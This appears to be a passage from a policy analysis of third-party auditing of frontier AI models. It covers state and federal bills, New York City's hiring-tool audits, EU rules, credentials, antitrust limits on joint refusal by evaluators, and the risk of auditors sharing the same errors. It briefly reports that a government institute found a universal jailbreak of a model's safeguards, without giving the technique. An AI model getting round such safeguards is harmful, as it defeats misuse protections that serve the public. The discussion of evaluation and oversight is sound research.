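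Accountants can most easily claim the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards", because it is already their name for the rules on auditing financial statements. Those rules are poorly suited to auditing a plan for preventing biological attacks. The AICPA's attestation standards fit better, since they cover reports on other subjects that an accountant can measure against stated criteria. The AICPA's standards board has proposed revisions that address emerging areas of assurance, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Climate reporting also provides a precedent, since California's air regulator named AICPA standards as one framework it might accept, according to CalCPA's *Leading the Charge on Climate Disclosure Assurance*.

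Attestation standards would make auditors more alike in how they plan their work, keep evidence and word their conclusions. They would not specify how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task. To make that uniform, evaluators such as METR would have to publish methods that others adopt. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the Illinois bill, expects that developers could hire either the Big Four or members of the AI Evaluator Forum, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. If developers hire from both groups, there may be two versions of accepted practice. To check a developer's promise to test every model, an accountant might examine signed records of the tests, while an evaluator might rerun some of them.

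A state agency could choose between these approaches. NYU Stern suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency issue guidance on what makes an audit adequate, though the guidance would not be binding.

Courts would come last, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law and a judge would see an audit only after a dispute. The judge would probably hear expert witnesses on what most auditors do, but common practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have brought a weather warning. Few tugs carried them at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution. That was a negligence case, and a statute that refers to accepted standards may give a judge less freedom to demand something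 better.

Accountancy went through a similar stage between the federal rule of 1941 and the profession's approval of general standards in 1948. Legal wording that refers to standards can therefore lead a profession to write them.

Illinois requires each audit report to describe its methods and name the people involved. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with permitted redactions. After the first round, auditors will be able to see how their competitors interpreted the same law. This should encourage them to copy one another, and may lead to a common practice sooner than any court case would. But they might copy the cheapest method that nobody has challenged.

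### Can a state require auditors who don't exist?

Trade associations argued that Illinois's audit requirement would be impossible to meet. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice, an association of internet companies, says that no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods exist for such audits, so companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk a penalty. It also asks how an auditor could assess terms such as "meaningful" human oversight, which might require a person to review every decision or only every tenth.

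A second association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked the governor to veto the bill. *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) argues that the state should first settle whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to ensure consistency, and whether auditors need a licence or certificate. CCIA preferred Virginia's approach of studying the feasibility of independent verification and of licensing the organisations that do it.

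Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that lawmakers had looked into this. He told Capitol News Illinois that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work (*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Lawmakers had also moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028. NYU Stern adds that the requirement will itself encourage people to develop the missing expertise and methods.

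Didech is more convincing than the trade associations on whether anyone can do the audits. The law requires auditors to be competent but doesn't require a certificate, and auditors in many industries already check whether companies kept their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to buy these audits, supported the bill. The trade associations represent companies that would rather not be audited, but CCIA's question about consistency is a good one. Didech's answer doesn't address it, because many capable firms could still reach different conclusions about the same developer.

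Waiting is also risky. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it disappeared during months of negotiations with heavy industry involvement, according to NYU Stern. A state that studies the question first may never return to it, though acting without that study may lead to rules written around whichever auditors happen to be available.

### Federal bills

Congress could replace this patchwork with a federal licence, but has not done so. Kalkar and colleagues describe two proposals from the summer of 2026. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have required audits of frontier models twice a year by IVOs licensed mainly by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, also called for an assessment every six months, by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department.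 Under either proposal, the licensing authority would make the important decisions about auditors' qualifications.

The discussion draft would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This might attract evaluators who cannot afford to be sued by a trillion-dollar company. But it would remove one reason for IVOs to be careful, so the law would have to rely more on the threat of losing the licence.

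In September, MLex (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act, which had not advanced, would override state laws on third-party audits of frontier developers. Its sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place, and that neither it nor the other major proposals on frontier AI have become law. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress differs on credentials because it would not require evaluators to hold a licence, The Next Web reported in October.

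If Congress passes a law requiring independent audits at least equivalent to those Illinois requires, the state can let developers comply with its law by following the federal one instead.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City required AI audits before there was an agreed body of auditors. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit.

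The city's rules bar anyone too closely involved with a tool from auditing it, but require no qualifications of auditors. They do prescribe a calculation, in which the auditor divides the selection rate of each sex and ethnic group by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The rules set no minimum ratio, though American employment lawyers often treat one below 0.8 as a warning sign.

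Auditors who apply the same formula can still get different results if they use different data. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60. At other employers, the same tool selects 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women. The rules allow the auditor to pool all the data if the first employer has contributed its own. The tool's pooled selection rates are 41% for men and 39% for women, which raises the ratio to 0.95 and hides the problem at the first employer.

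Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for an earlier study, *Auditing Work* (2024), and found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. They identified four auditor roles, each offering different services. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. The researchers concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system, partly because it left auditors and their clients to define its key terms.

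Few employers publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Nearly all the reported ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, the auditors may have been lenient, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the law gives employers considerable freedom to decide that their software falls outside its scope.

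Neither study gave two auditors the same tool to audit, so the level of agreement between auditors is unknown. The nearest evidence concerns the officials who enforce the law. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that New York City's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Those reviews covered compliance with the law rather than bias in the software, but they show that two public bodies can reach very different results on an apparently simple question.

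Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations. New York defined the calculation but left almost everything else about the audit undefined.

### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year, covering matters such as how they handle illegal content and assess risks to society. The auditor must have technical competence, proven expertise in risk management, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics. It may not accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

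As in Illinois, the audited company chooses the auditor and is the first to judge whether that auditor qualifies. Most platforms hired one of the Big Four for the first round of audits, while the foundation behind Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a specialist in AI governance. The rules require a high level of assurance but let auditors choose their tests and decide how serious a lapse must be before it affects the conclusion.

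An auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Small differences between auditors can therefore have a large effect on the overall opinion. If two firms checked the same platform against 40 obligations and agreed on 39, they could still publish opposite opinions.

Researchers can't tell from the published reports how often this would happen, because each platform has one auditor at a time. A harsh report may reflect a strict firm or a badly run platform. Researchers could learn more from platforms that change auditors, as Francis and colleagues did with companies' accounts, but with only a few dozen platforms they will have to wait years for enough cases.

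### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act requires a public authority to assess organisations before they carry out compulsory checks. These organisations, called notified bodies, examine some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. They will mostly examine certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Developers of most other high-risk systems may check their own compliance, and notified bodies do not approve general-purpose models as such.

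A notified body must have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available. These staff need experience with the relevant types of AI system and with data and computing, and must know the Act's requirements. The body may use subcontractors, but it must have enough expertise of its own to judge their work. This requirement is stricter than Illinois's rule, which counts experience of contracting with experts towards competence.

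The Act relies on the organisation to show that its staff are competent, and on national authorities to check. It does not require individual staff to hold a certificate. It also obliges notified bodies to take part in a coordination group, directly or through representatives, and to keep up with the relevant standards. That gives their staff a reason to learn how others interpret the same rule, much as members of a professional body do. An American state could cheaply set up a similar group, and SB 813's working groups could become one if California kept them going after 2028.

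### How a law could make a credential binding

A legislature can make a credential compulsory for AI auditors by banning anyone without it from doing the work. A professional body could then stop auditors from working by revoking their credentials, but the ban would also shut out good auditors if the credential were based on the wrong examination.

Illinois could use a gentler method and state in guidance that it will normally accept a particular credential as proof of "demonstrated competence". Developers would then have a reason to prefer auditors who held it, because hiring one would reduce their legal risk. A research group without the credential could still qualify by submitting past evaluations or passing a proficiency test. If the credential turned out to be poor, the agency could withdraw its guidance without asking the legislature to change the law.

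In California, the agency could use its power to adopt further standards of competence for registered auditors, but these might not apply to the largest firms because of the accountants' exemption. It would have more freedom with IVOs, because it could refuse to designate any organisation, including an accounting firm, whose staff had failed to find planted faults.

Lawmakers could also reward developers that pass an audit. Suppose a company expects a 30% chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit, and a certificate from an independent verification organization (IVO) would cut that to 20% by creating the presumption of reasonable care that California dropped. The certificate would save the company an expected $20 million, probably far more than the audit would cost. Connecticut is piloting a milder version with up to five IVOs, in which companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence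 in civil cases.

Such a reward would create demand for IVOs without forcing anyone to hire one. It would also make a favourable conclusion more valuable, giving developers more reason to shop for a lenient IVO. A state that offers the reward should therefore choose the IVO itself, or at least recheck a sample of the certificates.

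## Could a professional body get AI auditors to refuse inadequate terms together?

Until Illinois's compulsory audits start in 2028, evaluators in the United States mostly have to bargain with developers over what they may see, how long they may take and what they may publish. An evaluator who insists on better terms can lose the work to one who accepts worse ones. A professional body could try to remove that risk by getting all its members to refuse the same poor terms.

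### The terms evaluators have accepted

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that failed. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators saw.

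Evaluators also differ in how much access they have to a model. With black-box access, they send it prompts and read the answers. With grey-box access, they also see some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and may be able to train the model further on their own data. White-box access is full access to the model. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often get only black-box access, so they can miss an ability that further training would bring out.

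Developers can withhold information about their own tests as well. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI assured it that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator can learn much less from such an assurance than from the results themselves.

The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows what can happen when an evaluator has limited access. The AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that got past OpenAI's safeguards against misuse for hacking, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model even though the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards.

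Competition between evaluators can't explain that case. The institute belongs to the British government and doesn't need OpenAI's fees, yet it could not make the company wait. Joint refusal would help only where a developer needs something from evaluators, such as a report that its customers or a regulator insist on seeing.

### Employee-like access, and who pays for it

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon endorsed the idea. An embedded evaluator can observe a model during training and question the people who build it, which would address many complaints about access.

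Anthropic's first partner was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but would like governments or pooled funds to pay in the long run, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Under the deal, Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can use other evaluators.

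Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic were already running a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture therefore has more than an evaluation fee to lose if it displeases Anthropic. It may still do excellent work, and nothing public suggests that it won the contract by asking for less access than others. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, but the signatories had no way to hold Accenture to that condition.

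A contract that lets an evaluator interview employees is also less useful if they fear that talking will put their jobs at risk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

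### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to a rival.

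Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that it claims a right to approve reports from evaluators new to it. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it has made major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

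The companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because details about how dangerous a model is may also help a competitor build it. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but weaken the evaluators' bargaining position, since they would lose their only client if they walked out. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company and an oversight body receive the full report, and the public receives a statement of the evaluation's result, scope and limits.

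Evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) also published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

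METR can do this partly because it is funded by donations, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. If Anthropic had objected, METR would have risked losing future access, but not a fee. A firm that pays its staff from developers' fees has a harder choice.

### A payoff table for two evaluators

A developer offers two evaluation firms, A and B, the same terms: one week, black-box access and a company veto on publication. The job would bring in $600,000 after costs. If only one firm accepts, it gets all the work, and if both accept, they share it. If both refuse, the developer offers four weeks, deeper access and no veto, and the firms share a job that brings in $1 million.

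| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A: $500,000; B: $500,000 | A: $0; B: $600,000 |
| **A accepts** | A: $600,000; B: $0 | A: $300,000; B: $300,000 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by accepting. If B refuses, A gets $600,000 by accepting instead of $500,000 by refusing, and if B accepts, A gets $300,000 instead of nothing. B is in the same position, so both accept, and each earns $200,000 less than if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public loses too, because it gets a one-week test whose results the developer can suppress.

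The two firms might both refuse without a professional body if they expect more offers like this one. Each could refuse until one of them accepts, after which both would accept every offer. Accepting first would then gain a firm $100,000 once and cost it $200,000 in each later round, so refusing pays if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round. But this works only if each firm can find out what the other accepted, which a confidential contract may prevent.

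A professional body can change the payoffs by making refusal a condition of its credential. If the credential is worth $400,000 to a firm and a breach has a 50% chance of being discovered, accepting inadequate terms has an expected cost of $200,000. When B refuses, A gets $400,000 by accepting and $500,000 by refusing, so neither firm gains by accepting alone. But when B accepts, A still does better by accepting too ($100,000 instead of nothing). It is therefore stable for both firms to refuse or for both to accept, and which outcome occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

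The members can remove that uncertainty by making breaches visible. If every report has to state how long the evaluator had, what it could see and who could change the text, a breach is certain to come out and costs the full $400,000. If A accepts, it would then get $200,000 if B refuses and lose $100,000 if B also accepts, and in both cases it would do better by refusing.

This assumes that the developer improves its offer after two refusals, but while audits are voluntary, it may simply hire nobody. If the chance that it improves its offer is q, refusing together is worth $500,000 × q to each firm. That is more than the $300,000 each would get with no rule only if q is above 60%. But once breaches are visible, the threat of losing the credential is enough to keep members refusing if q is above 40%. When q is between 40% and 60%, members would therefore follow a rule that leaves them with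 less money than having no rule. Some would do so gladly to protect the public, but others might leave the professional body.

### How an outsider can undo the rule

A third firm, C, has no credential and accepts the developer's first offer. It earns $600,000, and A and B get nothing. At first A and B keep to the rule, because taking a share of the poor job would bring each at most $300,000 and cost it a credential worth $400,000. But a credential that brings in no work won't be worth $400,000 for long. Once its value falls below $300,000, A and B can gain by breaking the rule, and the agreement ends.

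The people who rely on the reports could prevent this by discounting C's. If deeper access costs the developer $3 million in staff time and delay, and a report its customers trust brings in $5 million of business, the developer gains $2 million, before fees, by hiring A or B. If customers discount C's report so heavily that it brings in only $1 million, the developer will choose A or B. If customers can't tell the reports apart, C's report also brings in $5 million without the cost of deeper access, and the developer will choose C. So a professional body that wants its members to refuse poor terms must also teach customers, insurers and regulators to ask what terms the evaluator worked under.

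### What evaluators have agreed so far

Evaluators have already written down some common terms. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of independent evaluations. Its 26 authors include Beth Barnes and Chris Painter, METR's chief executive and president, and Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for assurance levels and an accreditation programme. In its open letter of September 2026, the forum made stricter demands for embedded evaluators.

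AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This is sensible but hard to enforce, because evaluators may disagree about whether, say, a week of black-box access is sufficient. Charnock and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. They propose three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in ability might require grey-box access with substantial information, and a step change might require white-box access.

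A rule based on those levels would make breaches much easier to identify. A member who accepted black-box access to a far more capable model would clearly have broken it, though people could still argue over what counts as a significant jump in capability.

Evaluators do not need the forum's approval to work, so one that ignores AEF-1 risks only its reputation and perhaps its good relations with other evaluators. These matter in a field this small, but losing them would not much worry a large consultancy with other lines of business.

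Some evaluators have gone beyond the common standard, AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows it and also keeps some test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. It does not let developers redact results to hide unfavourable findings, and when it redacts anything itself, it states whether this materially affects its conclusions. But a developer with the right to approve publication could still block a whole report, and SecureBio is in the tier of Anthropic's evaluators that needs such approval. A common rule on publication would therefore have to cover vetoes as well as redactions.

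METR's experience at OpenAI shows how difficult it is to hold out for better terms alone. METR proposed a wider scope in October than the one it accepted in November. Accepting was reasonable, because a narrower look inside the company may still reveal a lot. A strict rule against inadequate terms would have to allow such compromises, or it would keep the best evaluators out of the places where they could learn most.

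### The developers' own forum

Developers have an organisation of their own, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The developer chooses when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them, depending on the model, the risk and the assessors' qualifications.

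AEF-1 starts with what an evaluator needs to reach a conclusion, while the report from the developers' forum starts with the developer's own questions. It describes members' practices without prescribing any, because no agreed standards existed.

Evaluators could use the Frontier Model Forum's guidance in negotiations. It acknowledges that repeating a developer's test may require a nearly identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules, and it recommends enough time for a thorough review of the developer's safety argument. An evaluator who gets only a week and a summary can point out that these terms fall short of what the developer's own association describes.

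### What happened when anaesthesiologists tried this

American medicine has a precedent for using a credential to make members refuse work. The American Medical Association has long told doctors not to take part in executions, but it cannot revoke a doctor's licence or certificate. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies specialists, adopted the association's position. An anaesthesiologist who takes part in a lethal injection, even by monitoring the prisoner or giving technical advice, may now lose her certification. She could keep her state licence, but many hospitals want certified specialists, so she has a strong reason to keep the certificate.

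The rule seems to have influenced at least one prominent specialist. Mark Dershwitz, an anaesthesiologist who had often testified for states about their execution drugs, stopped in 2014. Ohio officials had said publicly that they had consulted him, and he feared he could lose his certification as a result. His credential was valuable and his involvement had become visible, and the payoff table predicts that a member will refuse under those conditions.

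States still carried out 46 executions in 2010 and 43 in each of the next two years. They could use paramedics, nurses or doctors from other specialties, and many states keep the names of the people involved secret. Executions became less common later in the decade, but drug manufacturers' refusal to supply prisons and a decline in death sentences are more likely reasons than the board's rule.

It is hard to tell how many anaesthesiologists the rule deterred. The board is not publicly known to have revoked a certificate under it, which could mean that nearly everyone complied or that nobody detected any breaches. Most would probably have refused even without the rule.

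A state can also overrule a body that tries to stop doctors from taking part in executions. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board, which licenses doctors, threatened to discipline any who did more than attend an execution. In 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that the board lacked this power, because state law required a doctor to be present.

A credential can likewise keep AI auditors from taking a job, but the audit can still go ahead because the developer can use consultancies, academics or its own staff instead. Unlike the prisons, though, a developer wants a report that outsiders will believe. That gives auditors an advantage, provided outsiders care who wrote the report.

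### Three Supreme Court cases

American competition law limits what auditors may agree to refuse. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. Professions and non-profit bodies have no general exemption.

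In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and a profession may not justify a restraint by claiming that its field is an exception. AI auditors would face the same objection if they argued that competition itself makes audits unsafe. The court did accept that some ethical rules can promote competition, for example by preventing deception.

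*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is closer to the evaluators' situation because it involved professionals who jointly refused a customer's terms. Insurers wanted X-rays to check whether the treatment patients claimed for was necessary. A group of fewer than 100 dentists agreed not to send them, arguing that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might deny necessary care. The Federal Trade Commission ruled the agreement illegal, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ruling. A joint refusal may therefore be illegal even if the group is small and sincerely concerned about quality.

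Evaluators could argue that their case differs from the dentists' because the dentists withheld information from the people who wanted it, whereas a rule on access and publication would give readers of audits more information. A developer could reply that it is the customer and that the rule would make the quick, confidential test it wants harder to buy, and it is unclear which argument would win.

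*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerns how a standards body applies its rules. The society, a non-profit, published a safety code for boilers. Volunteers on one of its committees, including an executive of a company that made a boiler safety device, helped produce an official letter implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe. The company's sales staff then used the letter against the competitor. The court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it.

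The AI Evaluator Forum could face this danger if, for instance, METR's staff helped decide whether a rival evaluator had broken AEF-1. A professional body should therefore keep competitors of the accused off disciplinary panels, publish the reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. Those safeguards would cost money, which a small association may not have.

### Which rules could AI auditors adopt?

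No court has yet ruled on an agreement among AI auditors, so any classification is a prediction:

| Rule for members | Prospects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State in every report the access, the time and any redactions | Likely lawful | Buyers learn more, and members can still accept any terms |
| Give no overall conclusion if the evidence is too thin | Likely lawful | Protects the meaning of a conclusion, and limited tests stay on sale |
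| Accept no fee that depends on the findings | Likely lawful | Protects independence, and accountants have a similar rule |
| Refuse any job with a veto on publication or less than 20 business days | Doubtful | Removes a cheaper service, but may make reports more reliable |
| Do no other business with a developer they assess | Doubtful | Protects independence, but could shut out large competitors |
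| Charge at least a set daily rate | Likely unlawful | Fixes prices |
| Boycott a developer until it raises its fees | Likely unlawful | Uses joint pressure to raise prices |

Part of the rule on fees has a precedent in accounting. The Federal Trade Commission challenged the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants over its bans on commissions and on fees that depend on results. A 1990 settlement required the institute to drop much of both bans but let it keep them for clients whose accounts its members audit.

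In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. Many people thought the pay was too low, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing. AI evaluators who want more money for longer tests should therefore each negotiate it on their own.

The legally doubtful rules would be easier to defend if members held a small share of the market, because developers could still buy the service elsewhere. But the fewer evaluators a rule covers, the more easily outsiders can undermine it by accepting the terms that members refuse. A professional body could reduce the legal risk by applying the rule only to work sold under its credential. Members could then still run a one-week private test, as long as they did not present it as a certified audit.

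Evaluators can also set their own terms independently, as SecureBio has done. Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law on access, and the Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since the 1960s, even when the lobbyists would profit from the law. Before adopting a rule that might be illegal, the AI Evaluator Forum could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposal.

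The rule against unsupported conclusions is probably the most promising, because it lets members accept poor access without approving the result. Similarly, if a client keeps accountants from seeing enough evidence, they may have to state that they cannot give an opinion, and the SEC does not accept annual accounts with such a statement. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result of an AI evaluation, so that a developer can't gain by withholding information. An evaluator in the position of Britain's institute in April 2026 would report that it had found a jailbreak and could not confirm the repair. The developer could still release the model, but without a favourable conclusion from a member.

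## When would uniform practice make AI auditing worse?

Common courses, codes and joint refusals would all make AI auditors more alike. This makes auditing worse when several auditors check the same system and any of them can raise the alarm, because an auditor who thinks like her colleagues will miss the problems they missed. The similarity does help when a developer is shopping for a lenient opinion, since a second auditor who judges like the first won't give a more lenient one.

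### Three auditors and one flaw

Suppose three auditors examine a model with a dangerous flaw, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. If they think exactly alike, they all miss it whenever one does, so the probability is still 20% and the two extra audits don't improve the chance of finding the flaw.

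Real auditors probably fall somewhere in between. If they judge as one on half of all flaws and independently on the rest, the correlation between any two auditors' errors is 0.5, and all three miss the flaw with probability 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.008 ≈ 10.4%. The same calculation gives these figures:

| Correlation between errors | One auditor misses the flaw | All three miss it | All ten miss it |
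|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.8% | Almost 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding seven more auditors of the same kind to a group of three hardly helps. Replacing one of the three with someone whose errors are unrelated to the others' would cut the chance of a miss from 10.4% to 2.4%.

A common course might still be worth having if it made each auditor better. Suppose it halves an auditor's chance of missing a flaw, from 20% to 10%, but leaves all auditors thinking alike. If three auditors' errors used to be independent, the chance that all three miss the flaw rises from 0.8% to 10%. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.5, the three do about as well as before. An auditor working alone improves. Illinois will require only one auditor per developer each year, so this course would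 make its audits better, at least in the first year.

Variety also produces more false alarms. If each auditor wrongly objects to 10% of sound systems, three auditors whose errors are independent will raise at least one false alarm on about 27% of those systems, while three identical auditors will do so on 10%. Somebody has to investigate each alarm, and a developer that receives many false ones may stop taking alarms seriously.

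A company can hire several evaluators and still have only one examine each risk. OpenAI's four assessors have different assignments, so only one of them may examine a given risk. In its open letter, AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas", but a company could meet that request by assigning one organisation to each area. The arithmetic above supports assigning at least two to each of the most serious risks.

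### Do evaluators already think alike?

Kalkar and colleagues fear a "monoculture" of evaluators who worry about the same dangers and find the same evidence reassuring. They say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies. They also quote the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, September 2026), which describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and company employees, who often share professional and social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk.

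The evidence for this claim is thin. Kalkar and colleagues present no data of their own on what evaluators believe. They cite the 15 interviews by Groves and colleagues as evidence of the overlap in staff, but Bogen co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent sources.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman maps some of the ties between the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, AI companies, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. For instance, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another member, Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and for one of the charities. Bak-Coleman made the map with extensive help from AI and says that it is not exhaustive. The pattern also extends beyond his list, since Miles Brundage led policy research at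 OpenAI before he launched the audit institute AVERI, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Shared employers and funders are a reason to suspect that evaluators make the same errors, but they don't show that evaluators do. METR has publicly disputed one of Anthropic's conclusions about risk, so these ties don't always produce agreement. A former employee of the audited company may also be a better auditor, because she knows which records it keeps and which tests it tends to skip. Finding out whether evaluators think alike would require giving the same cases to people with and without these ties and comparing what they miss.

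The overlap between an auditor and the developer's safety team may matter more than the overlap among auditors. If the auditor and the team each miss 20% of flaws and their errors are independent, the auditor will catch 80% of what the team missed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, she will catch only 40%.

Auditors who share a view of risk can also all overlook the same subject. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators and lawmakers concentrate on catastrophes and neglect everyday harms. They cite a proposal for test teams that include people with disabilities. If no auditor checks whether a blind person can use a benefits chatbot, even three skilled auditors will miss the fault.

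### Methods that become standard too early

A shared method does the most harm when it is flawed and nobody knows. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can apply a method perfectly and still draw a conclusion it can't support. They want methods to gain credibility from evidence of what they detect, not merely from wide use. Otherwise, they warn, a lucrative market could reduce evaluation to "streamlined checklists".

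Evaluators doubt that their methods are ready. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex.

New York City's law on hiring tools shows how uniform practice can go wrong. It requires auditors to compare selection rates between groups, and several people told Groves and colleagues that this was a poor measure of a tool's risks. One pointed out that the measure ignores accuracy. A program that chose applicants by lottery would select each group at about the same rate, so the ratio between the rates would be close to 1, the best possible result.

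A standard can also be too vague to exclude bad work. Another interviewee said that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, with either very little effort or an enormous amount, and that one could "build a Walmart between the two". Two auditors could agree that a company that did very little and one that did a great deal both comply, but a customer would learn almost nothing from their agreement.

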